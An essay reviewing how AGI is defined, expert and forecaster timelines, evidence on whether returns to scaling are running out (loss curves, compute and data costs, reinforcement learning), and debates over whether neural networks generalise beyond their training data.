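The standard also fell in commercial AI, though nobody announced a new definition. Early researchers judged a translation program by how far it fell short of a perfect translation, partly because a mistake in a government intelligence report could cause a political crisis. They assumed that the program would have to understand the text. Someone reading a foreign web page is glad to get the gist, so developers could succeed with programs that understood very little. This is fine by the practitioner's standard, since readers got something they wanted, but it becomes misleading when people take the product's popularity as evidence that the older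 problem has been solved. The complaint is weaker in 2026 than it was before large language models, because developers now also attempt work where the gist isn't enough, such as proofs that a computer checks line by line.

Some of the people who write definitions have money at stake. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 to help OpenAI build it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers DeepMind's levels harder to manipulate than a single threshold, because they spread a system's rating over several levels. But it notes that there is no formal procedure for revising the levels and that the choice of tests remains tied to DeepMind.

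### What experts expect

The survey result that sceptics cite most often comes from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (hereafter AAAI (2025)). According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), 24 experienced researchers worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and also surveyed the wider research community. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

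The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* has a headline narrower than the survey question, which covered current AI approaches in general. But the question asked only about scaling them, so "unlikely" should be the answer both from someone who thinks neural networks are hopeless and from someone who, like Sutskever, expects deep learning to succeed after one more invention. The 76% therefore supports the claim that scaling alone is insufficient, but doesn't show how many respondents thought deep learning was a dead end. The "current approaches" they had in mind are also about two years old now.

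Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists under the 90th-percentile definition. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

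Multiplying by the 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even chance comes in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The panel is also forecasting its own future agreement. If its members raise their standards as AI improves, as Legg suspects sceptics do, a system could meet the written definition some time before they agree that it does.

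The panel has been too cautious about at least one near-term measure. When the survey began, the best 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that covered most of that increase. This is only one benchmark, and progress on software tasks may be weak evidence of progress in other professions.

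Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to meet a stricter standard that includes robotics.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare forecasts like these for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They include a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave two very different dates:

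| Forecast | What has to happen | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weaker question (July 2026) | AI passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question (July 2026) | AI passes harder tests, including robotics | 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts (spring 2026) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
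| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions. On Metaculus, the harder definition adds about four years. In the survey of researchers, moving from every task to all labour adds 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to deploy machines throughout the economy. That seems too simple to me, because a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job made up of those tasks. Part of the gap probably comes from how people react to the word "labour". Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

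The dates don't follow the difficulty of the definitions either. The stronger Metaculus question includes robots and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition does not, yet the institute's experts give a date 18 years later. Their definition is harder in other ways, since it covers every desk job. But the forecasters also differ, and people who choose to answer Metaculus questions may be more optimistic about AI than the experts the institute recruits.

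Experts disagree even when they all answer the same question, which is the best evidence that definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. Even under one fixed definition, the typical expert's middle range for AGI spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

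Picking the group with the best record doesn't settle the matter either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of expert and finds that all have shortened their timelines in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. AI researchers' median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. Both surveys used the same definition, but AI models had changed in the meantime.

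Different definitions of AGI can explain why Wilson thinks it is here while other researchers put it decades away. But Sarma and colleagues report that even people who agree on the definition, work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions. Much of that remaining disagreement is about whether current methods will keep improving as developers scale them up.

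## Whether returns to scale are running out

People who expect scaling to stop producing better models usually argue from cost. A model's loss falls as developers add compute, but each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. Developers also need more text to make good use of the compute, and both text and money are finite. They conclude that developers will eventually be unable to afford the next gain and progress will stop.

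The evidence for diminishing returns is good, and text and money are finite. But the conclusion that returns to scale are running out also depends on two assumptions that people rarely state, that a model's abilities stop improving when its loss does and that developers keep using the same methods. A better method can reach the same loss with less compute.

### A formula for diminishing returns

Researchers call the relation between compute and loss a scaling law, though it is only a curve they fitted to experiments, and it may not hold for much larger models. In its simplest form:

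*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

- *L* is the model's loss on text it has not seen.
- *C* is the compute that goes into training.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute developers added. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the floor is above zero.
- *A* is the amount of loss above the floor when *C* is 1.
- *a* is the exponent, which determines how quickly that amount shrinks.

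More compute can only reduce the part of the loss above the floor, *L* − *E*, called the reducible loss. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−*a*), so if *a* is 0.05, it falls by about 11%. Halving it would then take 2^(1/*a*) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

The 0.05 comes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve without a floor. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor, a level of loss that scaling cannot reduce. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) restates the Chinchilla formula, which has separate terms for the number of weights and the number of training tokens. If developers split their compute well between the two, Hoffmann's fitted values give an exponent of about 0.15. A tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the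 reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, and a hundredfold increase removes about half.

| Compute | Reducible loss if *a* = 0.05 | Reducible loss if *a* = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 times | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 times | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 times | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Returns diminish in both columns. Even with the larger exponent, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 0.12 and the third only 0.06. But under the formula, more compute always helps. If progress stops, it will be because developers run out of something they need.

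### How much text and money are left

According to Constantin, the AI100 panel found in its November 2026 report that developers are already running short of new, high-quality data for scaling and that compute for frontier models costs too much.

In the best-known estimate of the stock of text, from 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The figure is adjusted for the text's quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on it. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

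Two rules of thumb give a rough estimate of how much data a model needs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and Hoffmann's results suggest using about 20 tokens per weight. A training run of 10^26 operations would then need about 900 billion weights and 18 trillion tokens. A developer that used the same number of operations to overtrain a smaller model, with five times as many tokens per weight, would need about 40 trillion tokens.

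Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. So most of them probably needed far fewer than 300 trillion tokens.

Under the Chinchilla rule, text only has to grow with the square root of compute, because weights and tokens grow together. Going from 18 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would therefore support about 280 times as much compute. Stanford HAI finds that the computing power used for AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If single training runs grew at that rate, a developer starting from 10^26 operations would use up the 300 trillion tokens in a little under five years. Developers who already train larger models, or who accept only the best text, would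 run out sooner. They could also use private text, video, or model-written text, but these are not all equally good substitutes.

Money may run out first. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, excluding failed experiments and salaries. A run a thousand times larger would cost about $140 billion, nearly a fifth of the $755 billion in capital spending that economists forecast for the five largest cloud companies in 2026. It would remove 29% of the reducible loss with the smaller exponent, or about 65% with the larger one. Chips are getting cheaper, so the actual cost would be lower, but developers can't keep repeating thousandfold increases.

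### What a loss of 0.76 means

Less than two weeks after the AI100 report, OpenAI published figures that seem to point the other way. They are its base models' losses on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The 2026 models are below 0.8, with one at about 0.76. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the figures as the first real evidence from a closed laboratory for the claim in his title.

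A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 over more than three years doesn't sound like much. In terms of probabilities, GPT-4 gave the correct next token about 40% on average, and the newer model gives it about 47%. (These are geometric averages, which is what the loss measures.)

But small differences in loss compound over a longer text. The chance that a model writes a particular 100-token passage exactly is e^(−100 × loss), which is about 3 million times as high at a loss of 0.76 as at 0.91. Both chances are tiny, and a program can be correct without matching the original word for word, but the example shows how a model can get much better at long tasks while its average loss falls only slightly.

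The average also doesn't show which tokens improved. Much of a computer program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program is for, and the probability a model gives the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 50%. The model's average loss falls by only 0.04, although it can now do something it couldn't before.

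OpenAI lists the abilities that came with each level of loss. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of chains of thought, and the models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is a good reason neither to infer from a slowly falling loss that abilities are improving slowly, nor to assume that the next drop of 0.05 will bring something equally impressive.

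### The "wall" of late 2024

The loss did not fall steadily. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. People in the industry noticed something similar at the time, and in late 2024 many said that AI had hit a wall.

Sutskever told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The next month he told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet. The investor Marc Andreessen thought the leading models were converging on the same ceiling. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, was more hopeful. He said that scaling laws are observations and not laws of physics, and that a new one was emerging for test-time compute.

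Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written that December, collects the news reports behind the mood. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with recent large training runs. Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus, then removed the release date from its website. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

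The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed instead that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as the scaling laws predicted, and that Anthropic kept it in-house to generate training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to score Sonnet's answers. This would have made commercial sense. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for the mid-sized one, and few customers will pay five times as much for a large model if a smaller one can be trained to do most of what it does.

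The two accounts are compatible, because a model can follow the scaling law exactly and still disappoint. GPT-4.5, widely reported to be Orion, came out in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that it took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for it, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service within five months.

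According to IT之家, Kaplan puts GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's test at 0.876. If the floor is 0.6, GPT-4's reducible loss was 0.31. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut this to 0.276, for a total loss of 0.876. The exact match is luck, since other floors and exponents would fit too. Still, "the wall" may have been little more than the diminishing returns that researchers had described four years earlier, combined with the very high cost of each step by then.

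Meanwhile, other models were improving quickly at nearly the same loss. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

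The heavily pretrained GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so the extra compute did help. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason with reinforcement learning, gained 15 and 22 points without a noticeably better base model. Similarly, Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a common limit on AI development, so he had a reason to pick examples in which loss is a poor guide to ability. They are still serious counterexamples to the assumption that abilities stop improving when loss does.

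Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on Epoch's index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. It also mentions that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If so, progress had already sped up when people claimed that scaling had hit a wall.

There are reasons to be cautious about the apparent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that developers changed several things within a few months, including reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the use of written reasoning, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Gains on the other measures may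 therefore be concentrated where developers trained hardest. Epoch's index and METR's horizons both rely on tasks with clear answers, so a flaw in such tasks could make both appear to accelerate.

The index has kept rising since. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro about 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt task lengths predicted from such scores, but it isn't evidence that the index has levelled off.

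### The price of reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning and test-time compute kept models improving after the gains from pretraining slowed, but both have diminishing returns too. A model learns something from every token it reads in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to earn a single score. Sixteen attempts at one problem, at 10,000 tokens each, total 160,000 tokens, which would cost $6.40 at Fable 5.2's list price. A million such problems would cost $6.4 million, although a developer pays less than list price to run its own model. If all sixteen attempts succeed, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so developers need a steady supply of harder problems whose answers they can check.

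When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's scores on a mathematics exam. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the compute was multiplied by the same factor. In a 2025 essay on how well reinforcement learning scales, Ord estimated from these charts that matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

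Test-time compute is also expensive. In December 2024 an early version of o3 solved 75.7% of a set of ARC puzzles. Using 172 times as much compute raised its score to 87.5%, which roughly halved its failures. Later models have beaten the higher score at a small fraction of the cost, so developers have since found much better ways to use test-time compute. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of a long answer recurs with every question, so it matters more to a practitioner.

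A reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning could have been a one-time boost. A developer that spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning can increase the reinforcement learning budget a hundredfold and only about double its total bill. Another hundredfold increase would raise the bill about fiftyfold. The commenter thought that reinforcement learning already cost nearly as much as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If the boost ended there, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

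*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* raised the similar possibility that reinforcement learning would have diminishing returns on a fixed pretrained model. It also described GPT-5's pretrained model as probably not much better than those of its predecessors, and OpenAI's graph has since confirmed this.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that part.

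This doesn't quite refute the 2025 worry, which was about reinforcement learning on top of an unchanged base model. At OpenAI, at least, the base models started improving again in 2026.

### How far to trust OpenAI's curve

METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's losses and found them falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. But the graph includes only about a dozen models, just a few of them from 2026, so the next model could change the slope a good deal.

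The test is also narrow, because OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which it considers the most useful guide to progress. Training on more code can lower that loss. Raschka cites adjusting the proportion of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI increased that proportion in 2026, part of the fall in loss would come from the model improving more at code than at other kinds of text. The same graph for a varied collection of books, articles and conversations would help to settle this.

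Another problem is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 910 ÷ 950, or 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4 rather than a near tie. An uncorrected change could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

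Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

The most serious gap is the floor, which OpenAI says it does not know. The same fall from 0.91 to 0.76 can mean very different things:

| | Floor of 0.6 | Floor of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reducible loss at 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
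| Reducible loss at 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Share removed | 48% | 25% |
| Compute needed if *a* = 0.05 | 550,000 times | 280 times |
| Compute needed if *a* = 0.15 | 80 times | 7 times |

If the floor on loss is high, OpenAI has achieved more so far but has less left to gain. OpenAI expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger increases in intelligence. That is plausible, because the remaining errors would be on the tokens that are hardest to predict. But then a flattening loss curve would not be evidence against OpenAI's view, at least until someone can say where the floor is.

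### More compute or better methods

Raschka would like the graph redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that version, nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods.

If Karpathy is right about GPT-4.5, ten times as much compute cut the loss from 0.91 to 0.876, a reduction of 0.034. The loss later fell from 0.876 to 0.76, a reduction of 0.116, which is more than three times as large. With unchanged methods, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss a little less than the one before, so as a rough estimate, the later reduction would have taken more than a thousandfold increase in under two years. At Stanford HAI's rate of 3.3 times a year, compute would have grown only about eightfold.

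So better methods, including better training data, probably account for most of the fall since GPT-4.5. This estimate relies on one outsider's figure for compute and assumes that OpenAI used compute reasonably efficiently when training GPT-4.5. If it didn't, compute accounts for more of the fall. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed. According to the comment about a one-time boost, AI companies were expected to finish their first gigawatt-scale data centres in 2026, so part of the fall may also come from an increase in compute that they can't repeat every year.

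Better training methods have much the same effect in the formula as extra compute. If a new method trains a model *g* times as efficiently, *C* becomes *g* × *C*, and the developer gets the loss of a run with *g* times the compute for the same money. The clearest public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up by METR's count.

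Some of those tricks won't work for a model thousands of times larger. They also took a lot of labour. METR estimates that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% gain in speed, and most of the time goes into ideas that fail. Developers have no scaling law for predicting what another year of research will bring.

Better methods can also lower the price of a model while its loss stays the same. When GPT-4o came out, it roughly matched GPT-4's loss at a quarter of the price per output token. Businesses that relied on the model would have noticed the lower price, even though OpenAI's graph appears to show a year without progress. Practitioners can benefit from falling prices for a long time while loss stays flat.

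This makes the AI100 panel and OpenAI easier to reconcile. The panel criticizes scaling in the strict sense of adding data and compute while keeping the same methods. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise us as much as the past five did if the current pace continues. OpenAI's losses are evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but they don't show that pretraining is getting cheaper to scale.

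OpenAI's next target is a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, where it expects further major abilities. With its current methods, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 27 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3 and the exponent 0.05, or about 46 times if they are 0.6 and 0.15. Either would take roughly three years if compute grows 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI reaches the target in 2027, better methods will probably be a large part of the reason. If the loss is still near 0.76 at the end of 2028, despite much larger runs, the argument from diminishing returns will look much stronger.

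For people who want general intelligence, the cost argument is convincing only against a plan to enlarge today's models and change nothing else. The leading developers are not following that plan. Their progress also depends on finding new methods, and OpenAI reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The improvements so far have still been to networks trained by gradient descent.

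### Questions that stay wrong

The argument might still succeed if error rates on tasks have a floor, whatever happens to the loss. Zhao and colleagues looked for one in October 2026. They tested 26 open models that answer questions about high-resolution images and whose language models have between 1 and 72 billion weights. Their formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula, but it predicts the share of wrong answers. One term shrinks as the language model gets larger, and another shrinks as the image is cut into more tokens. The floor is the share of answers that would still be wrong if the model size and the number of tokens both grew without limit.

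The median floor was 0.1% for both reasoning and perception tasks, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. More than half of the reasoning fits therefore had almost no floor. A minority with very high floors pulled the reasoning average up to 15.5%, compared with 7.3% for perception, so the higher average doesn't show that scaling generally fails to improve reasoning. A third of the reasoning fits had a floor of at least 20%, compared with a fifth of the perception fits. Reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images had the highest floor, at 78%.

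Individual questions varied just as much. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through each series of models and found that in 31% of cases, accuracy averaged below 20% across all model and image sizes. The questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing would get 25% with four options. So the models often chose the same wrong answer, which could mean that they share a blind spot or that the answer key is wrong. Either would keep accuracy low, but only a shared blind spot would be a limit of the models.

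The floors are also extrapolations from fairly small models. Zhao and colleagues varied model size and image detail but did not separately vary training compute or methods. Their results therefore can't show how a new training method would affect the questions the models still got wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models improved greatly with almost no change in their base models.

The study suggests that practitioners can cheaply check, before paying for a larger version of a model, whether it does better on the questions the current version gets wrong. For general intelligence, a few persistent weaknesses matter more than average performance, because a system that fails in one occupation doesn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, however well it does in the others.

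## Whether trained networks can handle what is new to them

Some questions may stay wrong in ever larger models because nothing in the training data is enough like them. Gary Marcus and François Chollet both base much of their case against deep learning on this possibility. The argument has three premises:

1. A trained network interpolates, which means that it fills the gaps between its training examples.
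2. General intelligence requires coping with situations that lie outside those examples.
3. More data moves the boundary outwards, but the network still fails beyond it.

If all three are true, scaling can't produce general intelligence, because some situations will always be missing from the training data. The argument matters less to practitioners, since most expense claims look much like earlier ones.

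### Squares, even numbers and distribution shift

Suppose a network learns to square numbers from examples between 0 and 10. If its neurons replace negative sums with zero, as many do, its output is a line made of short straight pieces. If 4 and 5 are neighboring examples, with squares of 16 and 25, a straight piece between them gives 20.5 for the input 4.5, close to the correct 20.25. Past the last example, nothing in the data bends the line, so it continues at a slope of about 20 and gives roughly 300 for the input 20 instead of 400. Examples up to 20 would fix that, but the network would then give about 1,200 for 40 instead of 1,600.

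Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its training data. A hospital can cause it just by buying a new scanner.

Networks can fail on new numbers even when those numbers are no bigger than the ones they trained on. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. Marcus reports that the networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. Adding neurons and layers didn't help.

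The way training updates the weights explains why. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110, and every even number ends in 0. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight has the weight's input as a factor, so if the last digit is always 0, the slope is zero for the weights applied to that digit, and training never changes them. The network also learns to output 0 as the last digit, because that is always correct during training.

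A person would probably guess that odd numbers get copied too. But the examples fit the rule "copy the number and make the last digit 0" just as well, and adding more even numbers can't rule it out. Anyone who extrapolates correctly has to start with some expectation about which rules are likely.

Developers can build such expectations into a network. If the same weights process every digit, a network that learns to copy the first three will also copy the fourth. Marcus accepts that convolution, which shares weights this way across an image, lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears, but he thinks it solves only one class of problem. Transformers also use the same weights for every token, so they won't necessarily fail as his 1997 networks did.

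### What Marcus and Chollet predicted

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no general solution yet for handling what is new to a network, and that this was the main reason to look for other methods. He cited failures in systems of the time, including one that had learned to play the video game Breakout but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. He also cited a study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who tested sixteen systems on answering questions about passages. When they added a distracting sentence to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

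Marcus also gave examples of what deep learning couldn't yet do. If someone defines a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21, people know at once whether they have one, but he said deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use it for common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models can now do both. Marcus can reply that the training data has grown to include many definitions and a lot of common sense, so it now covers these questions. Outsiders can't easily check this because they can't search the data.

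Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) describes a Tesla in self-driving mode that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over. Marcus proposed adding symbols, which are codes that stand for things and can be combined by fixed rules. In algebra, for example, *x* = *y* + 2 works for any value of *y*, even one nobody has tried before. He cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

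The essay made two predictions that people can now check. It suggested that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Models have since improved a good deal at all three, though partly through methods other than scaling. It also expected deep learning to be "only a tiny part" of any trustworthy AI.

In a later interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus described the problem as the difference between approximating a function and learning it. By that standard, the network that gives 300 for the square of 20 has only approximated squaring.

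Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, is more concerned with how much practice a system needs. He accepts that networks cope with small variations on familiar tasks, which he calls local generalisation, but he doubts that practice on many tasks prepares a system for one its developers never anticipated. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, which let other people test his view that no existing machine-learning technique looked capable of solving them.

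### A rule with one case missing

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) tests the first premise directly with a small experiment. Gray trained transformers with only two layers to predict how a row of cells changes, where each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among the cell and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. This rule is the three-input version of "exclusive or", the function that the perceptron could not learn.

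Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray chose one of them and left it out of the scoring, so that the network never learned directly whether its prediction for that pattern was right. Suppose the missing pattern is 1,1,1, for which the right answer is 1:

| Visible patterns | Cells that differ from 1,1,1 | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0,1,1 and 1,0,1 and 1,1,0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0,0,1 and 0,1,0 and 1,0,0 | 2 | 1 |
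| 0,0,0 | 3 | 0 |

The three most similar patterns all give the wrong answer. If all seven patterns vote, 0 wins four to three, and giving more weight to the closer ones can't make 1 win. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity must fail here, whichever of the eight patterns is missing.

The transformer received one indirect training signal, because it had to predict four rows in succession, using each prediction as the input for the next. Under this rule, every cell helps determine three cells in the following row, so one wrong value makes three later values wrong. Training did score most of those later values, and backpropagation could carry the error back to the original prediction.

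The transformer worked out the missing answer in only 8 of the first 80 runs, ten for each missing pattern. Gray then retried patterns that had failed at first, training for 220 passes through the data instead of 50, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The best models got the missing pattern right every time. Gray also checked two of them and found that they had learned the "exclusive or" function.

The controls make it fairly clear where the answer came from. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, received the same inputs and scores as the transformer. It predicted the visible patterns perfectly but got the missing one right less than 0.5% of the time. Gray also used a more complicated rule with 32 patterns, eight of them missing. The transformer succeeded in all ten runs when it passed its full probabilities from row to row, in one of ten when it rounded them to 0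 or 1 first, and in none when it predicted a single row.

In a second experiment, a transformer had to identify pairs of operations on whole numbers and apply them. Each run trained it on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and held out the other. Gray analysed four of the held-out pairs in detail. The transformer's average accuracy on them ranged from 28% to 73%, while the best of the simpler methods reached 18%.

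These results refute the claim that a transformer can only interpolate, at least if interpolating means going by similarity to known examples. "Never seen" is a little generous, though, because the evidence was in the training data, and Gray's calculations show that two successive rows are enough to determine the missing answer. The network inferred a rule from its consequences, which is a large part of what scientists do, but it needed 20,000 training examples and many passes through them to fill in one entry out of eight. The results therefore don't answer Chollet's complaint about efficiency. Gray presents the work as proof of what the architecture can do, and doesn't claim that any particular language model does it or that scaling will continue to bring improvements.

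### Altered problems and longer ones

Tests of full-sized models are harder to interpret. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 difficult problems from a standard collection and changed each so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and a Google reasoning model scored about 13 points lower. Some models used the familiar method without checking whether it still applied. The argument predicts such mistakes, but it doesn't predict that the models would still solve most of the changed problems.

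Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple drew a harsher conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. Reasoning models did well with few discs, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle.

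Alex Lawsen replied that the models had to write out every move and were running into limits on the length of their answers. When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could handle 15 discs. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

Lawsen's reply is convincing about the puzzles with no solution, but it doesn't show that the models could have carried out a thousand moves themselves. Failing to do so might have nothing to do with novelty, though, because even an average of one mistake per thousand moves would usually spoil a solution of that length, however familiar the puzzle is.

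Both studies used models that are well over a year old, so their exact numbers are of little use to practitioners, but the first study's method can still be copied. A law firm, for instance, could take fifty old cases, change one fact in each so that the correct advice is different, and see how much worse the model does on the changed versions. If its accuracy drops a lot, the firm should keep unusual cases for its lawyers.

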